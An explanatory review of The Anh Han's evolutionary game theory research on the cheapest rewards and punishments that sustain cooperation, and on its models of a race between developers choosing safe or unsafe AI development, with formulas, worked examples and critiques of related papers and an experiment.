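# The Anh Han's work on cost-efficient incentives for cooperation and its application to AI safety

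## Cooperation in a population that learns by imitation

The Anh Han, a researcher at Teesside University, studies the least an institution can spend to secure a given level of cooperation. The institution is an outside body that pays to reward or punish the players of a game but does not play itself. Han's examples include the United Nations and wildlife charities. The players are self-interested and would not cooperate if left alone. Payments can change that, but a payment that is too small or stops too early may be wasted, because the old behaviour returns.

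Han uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in a population when players copy the more successful ones more often. John Maynard Smith and George Price started the field in 1973 with a mathematical treatment of contests between animals. Because players in these models imitate others instead of reasoning their way to the best move, the models are better suited to studying how a whole population will change than what one well-informed party will do next.

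### Who did what

Han first studied the cost of incentives with Long Tran-Thanh and Nicholas Jennings of the University of Southampton. Their workshop paper, *The cost of interference in evolving systems* (Han, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2014), used simulations to explore two goals, a high level of cooperation and a low total cost. A two-page version, *The Cost of Interference in Evolving Multiagent Systems*, followed in 2015. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (Han and Tran-Thanh, 2018) formalised this as an optimisation problem with two objectives and derived the conditions under which a reward scheme reaches a chosen level of cooperation. Han later analysed the cost rigorously with the Birmingham mathematician Manh Hong Duong. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021)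 proved how the total cost depends on the size of the incentive, for both rewards and punishments.

Han did the work on AI with different collaborators. He, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts set out a research agenda in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019). Francisco C. Santos then joined them for the first full model, which *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes. In the model, developers race towards a powerful AI system and choose whether to take safety precautions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, provided most of the funding. Its grant page, *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), gives the sum as $224,747 and names Han as primary investigator. Teesside University dates the project from 30 November 2018 to 31 July 2021 and lists partners in Lisbon and Brussels.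 The grant supported Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, while Santos had Portuguese public funding.

Han also acknowledges the institute's grant in the preprint of *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (2021), written with Duong, although the project summary mentions only AI. However, Han's *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) lists the governance of AI development and cost-efficient interference as separate research directions. The two certainly share a model of learning.

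### Two games in which defection pays

Most of the budget work uses the donation game, in which two players meet once and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner a larger benefit b, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing.

| Payoff to | if the partner cooperates | if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | b − c | −c |
| a defector | b | 0 |

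If b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing, so the pair does better by cooperating. But when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A player earns c more by defecting, whatever the partner does.

The public goods game extends this to a group of n players. Each cooperator puts c into a common pool, the pool is multiplied by a factor r, and everyone in the group gets an equal share, whether or not they contributed. Since r is smaller than n, a cooperator gets back less than c from its own contribution. In a group of five with r = 3, it recovers 60 cents of every dollar it contributes.

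Now put N players in one population where anyone can meet anyone. The payoff gap, written δ, is a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's. In the donation game

δ = −(c + b/(N − 1)).

The extra term b/(N − 1) is there because a cooperator cannot be its own partner, and so meets one cooperator fewer than a defector does. With 100 players, b = 2 and c = 1, the gap is −1.02. In the public goods game

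δ = −c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))),

or about −0.45 for 50 players in groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1. In neither game does the gap depend on how many players currently cooperate. A defector's advantage is the same in a population of saints as in a population of cheats, and this keeps the algebra below short.

### Imitation, rare experiments and takeover

At each step two players come up at random. One of them, A, reconsiders its strategy, and the other, B, serves as the model. A copies B with probability

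1 / (1 + exp(−β × (B's payoff − A's payoff))).

The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly differences in payoff affect who copies whom. At β = 0, the probability of copying is one half whatever the payoffs. If B earns 1 more than A, then A copies B with probability 52.5% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 10. The rule also allows mistakes, since at β = 1 a player copies someone who earns 1 less about 27% of the time.

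The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs, because only the product of β and the payoff difference enters the formula. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Duong and Han cite behavioural experiments in which researchers estimated β, usually finding values that are not extreme and that differ between populations. Anyone applying these results to a real population would therefore have to measure β there first.

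Imitation cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, because nobody is left to copy. The models therefore let players occasionally switch strategies at random, which biologists would call mutation. Han and coauthors mostly assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next mutation occurs. The population then consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors nearly all the time.

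What matters is how easily a single newcomer takes over. The number of players using its strategy moves up or down by one at a time. If that strategy earns g more than the residents' strategy, a step down is e^(−βg) times as likely as a step up. Chaining these ratios together gives the takeover probability, known in the literature as the fixation probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−βg) + e^(−2βg) + … + e^(−(N−1)βg)).

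At β = 0, every term equals 1 and the newcomer takes over with probability 1/N, purely by chance. In the donation game with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1, a lone defector among cooperators takes over about 9.7% of the time, while a lone cooperator among defectors takes over about four times in a million.

The long-run share of cooperation follows directly. The population leaves the all-defector state at a rate set by the cooperator's takeover probability, and leaves the all-cooperator state at a rate set by the defector's. The share of time it spends cooperating is therefore the cooperator's takeover probability divided by the sum of the two. With a constant payoff gap this reduces to

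share of cooperation = 1 / (1 + exp(−(N − 1) × β × δ)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as the rule for a single act of copying, but N − 1 times as steep. A slight bias in each individual decision therefore makes the outcome for the population nearly certain. In the example above, the share of cooperation is 0.004%.

That share is a share of time. A level of 90% means that the population is entirely cooperative for nine tenths of its history and entirely uncooperative for the rest, not that it always has ninety cooperators and ten cheats in every hundred players. The difference matters a lot to an institution that wants to avoid even short collapses in cooperation.

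Comparing takeover probabilities also gives the definition of risk-dominance. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one is the one that more easily takes over a population of the other. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, give the condition for large populations. Write π(A,B) for what an A player earns against a B player. Then A is risk-dominant against B when

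π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B).

This inequality means that A earns more than B on average against an opponent who is equally likely to play either. In the donation game, the cooperator's payoffs against the two strategies add up to b − 2c and the defector's to b, so defection is risk-dominant whenever c > 0. In the AI race model, the same inequality gives the speeds and risks at which unsafe development spreads.

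### What the institution adds

The institution changes the payoffs by a fixed amount per head, θ. A reward raises each cooperator's payoff by θ; a punishment lowers each defector's by θ. In both cases the payoff gap moves from δ to δ + θ, and the share of cooperation becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(N − 1) × β × (δ + θ))).

For the donation game with 100 players, b = 2 and c = 1, the formula gives these long-run shares:

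| Incentive per head (θ) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 49.5% | 45% | 12% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 91% | practically 100% |
| 1.5 | 62% | 99% | practically 100% |

The tipping point is at θ = 1.02, where the incentive cancels the payoff gap. When selection is strong, cooperation rises from almost none to almost full as the incentive goes from slightly below that point to slightly above it. When selection is weak, payoffs have little effect on whom players imitate, and even an incentive 1.5 times the cost of cooperating leaves the population defecting more than a third of the time.

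Han and Tran-Thanh found the same tipping point with a more general method. They let the reward vary with the number of cooperators and showed that cooperation is at least as common as defection when the rewards per cooperator, summed over every number of cooperators from 1 to 99, total at least 101 in this game. A flat reward of 1 totals only 99, so it falls short even if the institution never stops paying.

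Reward and punishment of the same size thus have identical effects on behaviour in this model, but they differ in cost. A reward costs θ for every cooperator and a punishment θ for every defector, so which is cheaper depends on which mixes of cooperators and defectors the population passes through and how long it stays in each. Duong and Han also assume that each unit spent changes a payoff by one unit. This assumption is harmless when reward and punishment are studied separately, but a comparison of their costs depends on it. If punishment cost half as much as reward for the same change in payoff, the comparison would shift in its favour.

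### Why chance matters to the bill

Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, gave an earlier solution to the cost problem using a model without chance. They considered an infinitely large population playing the public goods game. The share of cooperators, x, follows the replicator equation, so it changes at the rate x(1 − x) times the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors. Individuals never copy a worse strategy by accident or switch at random. Wang and colleagues used optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system at least cost, to work out how the incentive should change over time to bring cooperation from a starting level to a target.

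Wang and colleagues' best reward and best punishment move the population along the same path, but at very different cost. In groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1, going from 50% to 99% cooperation costs 68.57 with rewards and 7.79 with punishments, and punishment is cheaper from almost every starting point. This is because near the target there are many cooperators to reward and few defectors to punish, so a small budget is enough for a heavy fine. Part of the difference comes from their cost measure, which uses the square of the institution's spending. Total spending without squaring is about 39 for the same rewards and 13 for the same punishments.

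Duong and Han object that in such a world the institution eventually has nothing left to pay for, because defectors never return once they are gone. With random switches, defectors do return and the institution has to spend again. They also object that the earlier analysis leaves out the intensity of selection, which determines whether an incentive has any effect worth paying for. Both objections seem right for an institution that has to sustain cooperation indefinitely. But Wang and colleagues let the incentive vary over time, while Duong and Han fix one value of θ, so the later analysis does not simply replace the earlier one.

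The later analysis has a weakness too, because it assumes that random switches are very rare. Cimpeanu, Perret and Han (2021), in *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both*, simulated more frequent switching among 10,000 players on a grid. The players played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The cheapest scheme that made 99% of offers fair cost 999 when one update in 10,000 was random and 487,514 when one in 100 was. When one update in five was random, no scheme they tried made even 90% of offers fair.

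The numbers from a different game on a grid do not apply to the donation game. The direction of the result is still a concern, because people in behavioural experiments often try new strategies. Duong and Han reply that the rare-switch method has proved useful well beyond its strict limit. That may well be true for predicting which strategy prevails, but it is much less clear for predicting how much the institution will pay.

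## Finding the cheapest reward or punishment

Suppose an institution wants cooperation for at least a share ω of the time. Solving the last section's formula for the long-run share of cooperation gives the smallest incentive per head that will do:

θ0 = ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β) − δ.

The −δ cancels the defectors' advantage, and the first term is a margin on top that depends on the target. In the donation game with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1, a target of 90% needs 1.24 per head and a target of 99% needs 1.48. At β = 1 the figures are 1.04 and 1.07. For any target above one half, stronger selection lowers θ0. (The text of Duong and Han has this the wrong way round, but their formula is clear.)

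The smallest incentive is not always the cheapest, because the total also depends on how many times the institution has to pay.

### Counting the payments

Duong and Han start counting when a newcomer appears, with even odds that it is a lone cooperator among defectors or a lone defector among cooperators. They stop when one strategy has taken over. In between, let v(i) be the expected number of steps that the population spends with exactly i cooperators. Then

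reward cost = θ × (1·v(1) + 2·v(2) + … + (N − 1)·v(N − 1)),

punishment cost = θ × ((N − 1)·v(1) + (N − 2)·v(2) + … + 1·v(N − 1)).

The payoff gap is the same at every mix of cooperators and defectors, so Duong and Han could solve for v(i) exactly. The numbers of payments are large because the institution pays at every step, and nobody changes strategy in most of them. With one cooperator among 100 players, the mix changes about once every 100 steps.

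For 100 players and very strong selection, their formulas give these expected numbers of payments:

| Incentive per head | Rewards | Punishments |
|---|---|---|
| below −δ | 25,937 | 30,887 |
| exactly −δ | 51,774 | 51,774 |
| above −δ | 30,887 | 25,937 |

For every β above zero, reward is cheaper than punishment when θ is below −δ and more expensive when θ is above −δ.

The reason is easiest to see under strong selection with θ above −δ. If the newcomer is a cooperator, it takes over, and the population passes through every mix on the way. The population spends as long with 10 cooperators as with 90, so the institution would need the same number of rewards as punishments. If the newcomer is a defector, it switches back after about 101 steps. Until then, there are 99 cooperators and one defector, so the institution would give about 10,000 rewards or 101 punishments in total. When θ is below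 −δ, the roles of cooperators and defectors reverse.

Any cooperation target above 50% requires θ to be above −δ. So if a unit of spending changes a payoff by the same amount whether it goes to reward or punishment, punishment is cheaper for every institution that wants cooperation most of the time.

### When a larger incentive costs less in total

The table also shows the number of payments falling sharply once θ moves away from −δ. At that point neither strategy has an edge, and the population drifts for a long time before one of them wins. In a very large population playing the donation game, the expected number of payments approaches

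(N²/2) × (ln N + 0.577) × (1 + e^(−β|θ − c|)).

The last bracket equals 2 at the tipping point and falls towards 1 on either side. If selection is strong, a slightly larger incentive θ ends the drifting, and the saving from making fewer payments can outweigh the higher cost of each one. If selection is weak, θ has to rise so much that the total cost increases.

Duong and Han proved that the total cost never falls as θ rises if β is at or below a critical value, F/(−δ). Above that value, the cost rises, falls and rises again. They proved that it falls exactly once for populations of up to 100 and conjectured the same for larger ones. F depends only on the population size and on whether the institution rewards or punishes. For rewards, F is 10.93 in a population of three, 6.65 in a population of four and about 3.15 in a population of 50.

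Their algorithm for finding the cheapest incentive follows directly:

1. Compute the payoff gap δ from the game.
2. Compute θ0 from the target.
3. Compute the critical β.
4. If the actual β is no higher than this, pay θ0.
5. Otherwise find θ2, the incentive at the bottom of the dip. If θ2 is below θ0, pay θ0, because θ2 would miss the target. If it is above, compare the two total costs and pay whichever incentive gives the lower one.

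Their worked example has three players, b = 1.8 and c = 1, so δ = −1.9 and the critical β for rewards is 10.93/1.9, or about 5.75. With u = e^(β(θ + δ)), the reward cost is

(9θ/4) × (5 + (4u − 1)/(1 + u + u²)).

At β = 10 this gives:

| Incentive per head (θ) | Share of cooperation | Expected rewards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 25% | 12.8 | 23.60 |
| 1.94 | 70% | 13.6 | 26.45 |
| 1.97 | 81% | 13.5 | 26.59 |
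| 2.16 | 99.4% | 11.9 | 25.61 |
| 3.00 | practically 100% | 11.25 | 33.75 |

An institution aiming for 70% cooperation could pay a reward of θ0 = 1.94, but raising the reward to θ2 = 2.16 cuts its cost by 3% and increases cooperation from 70% to over 99%. The same reward is cheapest for every target from 50% to 99.4%. For a target of 25%, θ0 is cheapest, at a cost of 23.60.

At β = 1, which is below the critical value, a 99% target costs more than a 70% target (50.6 versus 31.6). Duong and Han found that in larger populations with β well above the critical value, θ2 is cheapest for any target between 1% and 99%, so the exact target hardly matters.

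### Paying a population that already cooperates

The cost sums run from one cooperator to N − 1, so they omit the population in which everyone cooperates. An institution that has promised to reward cooperation must still pay all N players in that state, at every step, until the next defector appears. Because the model assumes that newcomers are rare, a successful reward scheme would spend most of its time and nearly all of its money there. A punishing institution pays nothing when everyone cooperates, but when everyone defects it must pay to punish all N players at every step until a cooperator appears.

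Averaged over the long run, this standing cost is ωNθ per step for rewards and (1 − ω)Nθ per step for punishments, where ω is the share of cooperation that the scheme achieves. The two are equal at θ = −δ, where cooperation is at 50%, which is the same crossing point that Duong and Han found. Above that point, by Duong and Han's calculation, reward costs about 19% more than punishment with 100 players and very strong selection. On the standing cost alone, reward costs nine times as much as punishment at 90% cooperation and 99 times as much at 99%.

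The saving in the worked example also disappears. Between newcomers, the institution would pay an average of about 4.1 per step at θ = 1.94 and 6.4 at θ = 2.16, so a long wait would wipe out the one-off saving of 0.83. The effect is the opposite for punishment, because a heavier fine makes the all-defector population rarer, which strengthens the case for going above θ0.

Later papers deal with part of this. Duong, Durbac and Han (2023) note in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* that the formula suits an intermediate timescale, long enough for one strategy to take over but too short for the next newcomer to appear. This timescale fits a temporary campaign but not a permanent regulator.

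The mixed scheme in the same paper mostly avoids the problem. At each step the institution either rewards every cooperator or punishes every defector, whichever is cheaper. Both change the payoff gap by θ, so cooperation is just as common as under either tool alone, and the cost is never higher. With equal efficiencies, 100 players, very strong selection and θ above −δ, the formulas of Duong and colleagues give about 6,900 payments, compared with 25,900 for punishment alone and 30,900 for reward alone. The standing cost is zero because a uniform population has either no defectors to punish or no cooperators to reward. However, the institution has to know the number of cooperators at every step. If one tool is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, the scheme uses only that tool.

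Another way to avoid the standing cost is to stop paying once cooperation is common. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, studied rewards that the institution pays only while there are at most t cooperators. The minimum reward then becomes

(1/t) × (ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β − (N − 1)δ).

When rewards are paid less often, each one must be larger to reach the same cooperation target. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.1 and a 90% target, the reward per cooperator is 2.46 if it is paid only when there are at most 50 cooperators, and 123 if it is paid only when there is one (t = 1). For t = 1, they proved that the total cost never falls as the reward rises, so the smallest reward that meets the target, θ0, is always cheapest.

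### Other games and networks

In *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025; journal publication February 2026), Duong, Durbac and Han dropped the assumption that newcomers are equally likely to be cooperators or defectors. They weighted the starting points to reflect that a population that mostly cooperates will mostly see lone defectors appear. Under very strong selection with a large enough incentive, reward then costs N − 1 times as much as punishment, or 99 times as much with 100 players. This calculation still leaves out the fully cooperative population, but it comes much closer to the long-run comparison than the 19% figure does.

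That paper mainly covers games in which the payoff gap changes with the number of cooperators. The formula for the minimum incentive stays the same, with the average gap in place of δ, but the cost no longer has a closed formula, so Duong and colleagues computed it numerically. In a prisoner's dilemma among ten players, as before, the cost rises, falls and rises again under strong selection. In the hawk–dove game, where two players contest a resource and backing down counts as cooperating, the reward cost only rises, while the punishment cost can still dip. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, costs rise to a peak, drop sharply and then level off.

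They also studied the collective risk game, a common model of climate action. Players in a group can give up part of what they have, and if too few do so, everyone may lose the rest. The dip in cost is more pronounced when that loss is more likely. An institution therefore needs to check in each game whether paying a little more would save money overall.

Most of these results assume that anyone can meet anyone. In 2018, Han and three coauthors simulated players on a square grid and found that rewarding cooperators only when few of their neighbours cooperate can be cheaper than basing rewards on the whole population. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, simulated 10,000 players, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, and looked for the reward that left the population best off after subtracting what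 the institution spent. That reward was often not the cheapest, even among rewards that produced about the same level of cooperation.

### Social welfare as the objective

That finding is a challenge to the earlier work from within Han's own group. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, developed it mathematically for populations in which anyone can meet anyone. Social welfare here is the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. In this model θ is the amount spent per head, and a is the reward's efficiency, so spending θ raises a cooperator's payoff by aθ. In the donation game each cooperator adds b − c to the total, receives aθ and costs the institution θ. With i cooperators, welfare is therefore

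i × (b − c + (a − 1)θ).

Nguyen and colleagues multiply this by the expected number of steps at each i and add up the results.

If a is greater than 1, each dollar spent is worth more than a dollar to the recipient, and welfare rises without limit as the reward grows. This result is hard to take literally because the model includes no budget limit and no cost of raising the money. A value of a below 1 is probably more realistic, and each payment then wastes (1 − a)θ.

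The best reward is then either zero or close to −δ/a. Under strong selection, cooperation jumps from rare to common when the reward θ passes −δ/a. A much smaller reward wastes money on the few existing cooperators and changes almost nothing, while a much larger one pays people more than was needed to get them to cooperate. If the best reward is positive, its distance from −δ/a shrinks in proportion to 1/(aβ).

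The reward that maximises welfare can be zero even when a larger one would make cooperation common. With 100 players, a benefit of cooperation b = 1.2, a cost c = 0.6 and a reward of efficiency 0.5, making cooperation common takes about 1.22 per head, but welfare turns negative above 1.2. An institution that only minimised the cost of reaching 90% cooperation would still pay the reward and leave everyone worse off on balance. As a rule of thumb, under strong selection a reward is worth paying only if its efficiency exceeds c/b.

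The target itself needs care when incentives are not one-for-one. From the paper's expression for the long-run share, the minimum spending per head is

(ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β) − δ) / a.

The formula printed in the paper divides only the first term by a. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, β = 1, a = 0.8 and a 90% target, the correct minimum is 1.30. The printed formula gives 1.05, which would produce practically no cooperation.

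Punishment does badly by this measure because it destroys value twice: the institution spends θ and the defector loses money as well. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best punishment is often zero. To show a positive optimum they used b = 5 and c = 0.2, a benefit 25 times the cost. They also proved that when the two tools are equally efficient, reward gives higher welfare than punishment at every level of spending per head if that efficiency is at least

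(N − 2) / (N + 2(N − 1)H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1).

For 100 players the threshold is about 0.087, so reward wins even if more than nine tenths of the money goes to waste.

This ranking depends heavily on the same omission as before, because the welfare sum also covers only mixed populations. When a = 1, payments cancel out of welfare and a larger reward only makes cooperation more common, yet welfare falls in the formula once the reward passes a certain size. This is because the population settles sooner, and the sum leaves out the benefits of full cooperation after that.

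If they did count, and newcomers were rare, the best reward for a below 1 would still be close to −δ/a under strong selection. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, a = 0.8 and β = 1, it would be about 1.35, compared with 1.28 for −δ/a. But the result for punishment would change completely, because a heavy enough fine keeps the population cooperative nearly all the time and is almost never imposed. Long-run welfare therefore approaches its maximum of N(b − c) per step whenever b exceeds c. A reward with a below 1 can't reach that level because it loses (1 − a)θ on every cooperator at every step. The ranking of Nguyen and colleagues may well hold for a short intervention, but under their own payoffs, punishment gives higher welfare when the intervention is lasting and defectors are rare.

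## Rewards and punishments in a race to develop AI

Han's work on AI still models a population whose members imitate one another, but it replaces the donation game with a race to develop AI. The first version of the model has no institution to reward or punish teams, and it shows the conditions under which they end up developing AI safely.

### The race and its three zones

Two teams compete to build a powerful AI system that takes W steps to complete. In each round, a team chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the team forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1, so a team that always chooses UNSAFE finishes in W/s rounds. In each round, the teams also split a benefit b from product sales in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish takes a prize B, and teams that finish together share it.

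Moving faster brings a risk of disaster. A team that always plays UNSAFE loses all its gains with probability p, and a team that plays UNSAFE half the time loses them with probability p/2. Han and colleagues also include monitoring, which can catch a team playing UNSAFE and cancel its benefit for that round. Monitoring makes little difference in a short race, because the prize is much larger than anything a team earns along the way.

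Their standard example has c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100. With a disaster risk of 60% and no monitoring, the average payoffs per round are:

| Payoff to | if the rival is always SAFE | if the rival is always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| an always-SAFE team | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| an always-UNSAFE team | 61.0 | 30.8 |

UNSAFE pays more whatever the rival does, yet two safe teams earn 51 each and two reckless teams earn about 31.

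The boundaries follow from the prize alone. Measure payoffs in units of B/W and ignore b and c. Two safe teams get 1/2 each. Two reckless teams get (1 − p)s/2 each, because they finish s times as fast but may lose everything. A reckless team gets (1 − p)s against a safe one, which gets nothing. Safety is therefore better for the two teams together when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads depends on risk-dominance, the test from the first section. It requires 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

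p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, safe development spreads without help. The dilemma zone lies between the two boundaries, where the teams would be better off developing safely but recklessness spreads. The innovation zone lies below 0.33, where reckless teams earn more even as a group. With five teams, the upper boundary rises to 0.94 because a single reckless team can take the prize from all the safe ones. The lower boundary stays at 0.33.

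The innovation zone depends heavily on measuring success per round. Two reckless teams share the same prize as two safe teams and may lose it, so their advantage comes almost entirely from finishing in two thirds of the time. If teams copied whoever earned most over a whole race, the boundaries in this example would be about 0.01 and 0.66, and the innovation zone would nearly disappear. Measuring success per round makes sense if a team that finishes early can immediately start on something equally valuable, but it is much harder to defend for a single race to a decisive technology.

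Han and colleagues also tried a conditional strategy, which starts SAFE and then copies the rival's last move. In a short race it changes neither boundary, because the reckless rival is already ahead by the time the other team retaliates. It does make a difference in a very long race, where the benefits along the way matter more than the prize. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, it is risk-dominant against recklessness once the disaster risk exceeds 0.25, although two reckless teams would earn more than two safe ones until the risk reaches 0.5. Between those values, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

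### Slowing rivals down or helping them along

In their later paper on incentives, Han and colleagues let the racers reward and punish one another. Racers give up some of their own development speed to do this, so there is no institutional budget to minimise, unlike in the last section. Punishers and rewarders always play SAFE. A punisher slows down any rival that has just played UNSAFE, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder speeds up safe rivals, for example by sharing staff or knowledge.

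Suppose first that punishment slows both sides by the same amount, a. The punisher never wins against a reckless rival, but it delays the rival's prize. In a race with many steps, punishers are then risk-dominant against reckless teams when

p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2a), for a up to s.

With s = 1.5, the boundary falls from 0.78 without punishment to 0.67 at a = 0.75 and 0.33 at a = 1.5. The strongest punishment therefore covers the whole dilemma zone, but it does so by stopping both teams completely. Punishers prevail only because they still finish races against other punishers.

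The outcome changes when punishing slows the punisher less. If a punisher gives up 0.2 of its speed to take 1 from its reckless rival, it moves at 0.8 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. Punishers are then risk-dominant at any disaster risk, even zero. This is desirable in the dilemma zone, but in the innovation zone it suppresses teams that would have earned more by going fast, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. In their simulations, punishment reduced reckless play across much of the dilemma zone, especially when it slowed the punisher little and the rival a lot, but the same conditions led to over-regulation at low risk.

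For rewards, let the effect be the speed that the recipient gains and the cost be the speed that the giver loses. Two rewarders each move at 1 + effect − cost, and they are risk-dominant against reckless teams when

p > 1 − (1 + effect − cost)/(3s).

With an effect of 3 and a cost of 1.5, the boundary falls to 0.44. However, a safe team that accepts help but gives none always beats a rewarder. The population therefore tends to move from recklessness to rewarding, then to safety without rewarding, then back to recklessness. Rewarders stay rare, but they give the population a way out of recklessness. In the innovation zone, the same cycle leads back to fast development, so rewards do no harm there by the racers' own measure.

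Punishers have a milder version of this problem. Once no reckless teams are left to punish, punishers earn the same as other safe teams, so they can disappear by chance and recklessness can return. When both kinds of incentive are available, punishers displace rewarders because punishers accept rewards without giving any. In the dilemma zone, punishment did at least as well as reward, except where giving a reward substantially lowered the giver's payoff but raised the recipient's by much more.

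The reward example assumes a generous increase in speed. Two rewarders move at a speed of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for a reckless team, and run no risk of disaster. Help on that scale removes the conflict between speed and safety, but it isn't clear that sharing staff or knowledge could speed teams up that much.

Han and colleagues advise using rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, since a mistaken reward does little damage. They note that data on a new technology's effects often arrive only after people have built it and used it widely. Where it is clear early on that the risk is high, as with new aircraft models or medical products, they favour strong sanctions. (Their later work on voluntary commitments looks for a way to avoid over-regulation without having to know the risk first.)

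### Who bears the disaster

The case for being careful with punishment depends on the innovation zone being real, which depends on whose losses are counted. Welfare in the race model is the average payoff of the racers, so it excludes customers and the public. In the main version, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. In the incentives paper, Han and colleagues justify this by arguing that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone. But users are not racers, so their losses are not counted either.

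Han and colleagues tested a shared disaster, in which a safe team loses part or all of its payoff when its reckless rival causes one. The boundaries for a short race did not move. This is limited evidence that sharing the disaster makes no difference, because a safe team facing a reckless one has already missed the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. The test also left the payoff to two reckless teams unchanged. If each of them could independently cause a disaster that ruined both, they would keep their gains with probability (1 − p)², and the lower boundary for s = 1.5 would fall from 0.33 to 0.18.

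Harm to outsiders matters more. Suppose two reckless teams cause a disaster with probability p, and it costs other people h times the prize. Counting that loss, safety is better when

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

If outsiders lose as much as the prize is worth, the lower boundary of the dilemma zone is 0.17. If they lose nine times as much, it is about 0.03. The upper boundary stays at 0.78, because the racers do not bear these losses and so copy each other as before. Most of what the original model labels innovation would then fall in the dilemma zone, and punishing it would not be over-regulation.

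Economists have since built models that assume a shared catastrophe from the start. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their development speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back to let safety catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself.

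This restraint doesn't depend on anyone punishing or rewarding the firms. The leading firm can reduce the danger to itself by pausing. In Han's short race, by contrast, a safe team can do nothing about a reckless rival and gains almost nothing from its caution. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

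The innovation zone remains even when firms share the disaster, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also earn more by racing forever than by keeping pace with safety when the danger is low enough. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to support if firms took social losses into account.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar problem with illustrative numbers. Three labs race for a commercial prize, a catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three, and each lab weighs only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe under racing at 75%. It falls to 33% if each lab weighs all the danger it adds but still competes for the prize, and to 12% if the prize no longer depends on speed but the labs still ignore most of the danger. A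 common speed limit that maximises the labs' joint payoff lowers it to 6%. The figures depend on assumed inputs, but they suggest that making developers bear all the losses from a disaster would not be enough while the prize still goes to the fastest. Gan also leaves out losses outside the labs.

### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a version of the race online for money. Each participant ran a company and played against one other. In each round they chose SAFE, which moved their company one step, or UNSAFE, which moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 point per round if both chose SAFE and 2 if both chose UNSAFE. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after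 each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the players tied, they split the points.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. By the risk-dominance test, the boundary in this game is a maximum of about 66%, so always playing UNSAFE should spread against always playing SAFE at 60%, and the reverse should happen at 90%.

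People did not behave that way. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, from the second round onwards. Participants chose UNSAFE 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the comparison between 60% and 90% and found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by their choices among six gambles, did not predict how they played either.

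The higher rate at 10% risk is less informative. Fernández Domingos and Han added that condition after seeing the first results, and 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% risk condition. Regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics found no statistically significant differences between risk levels.

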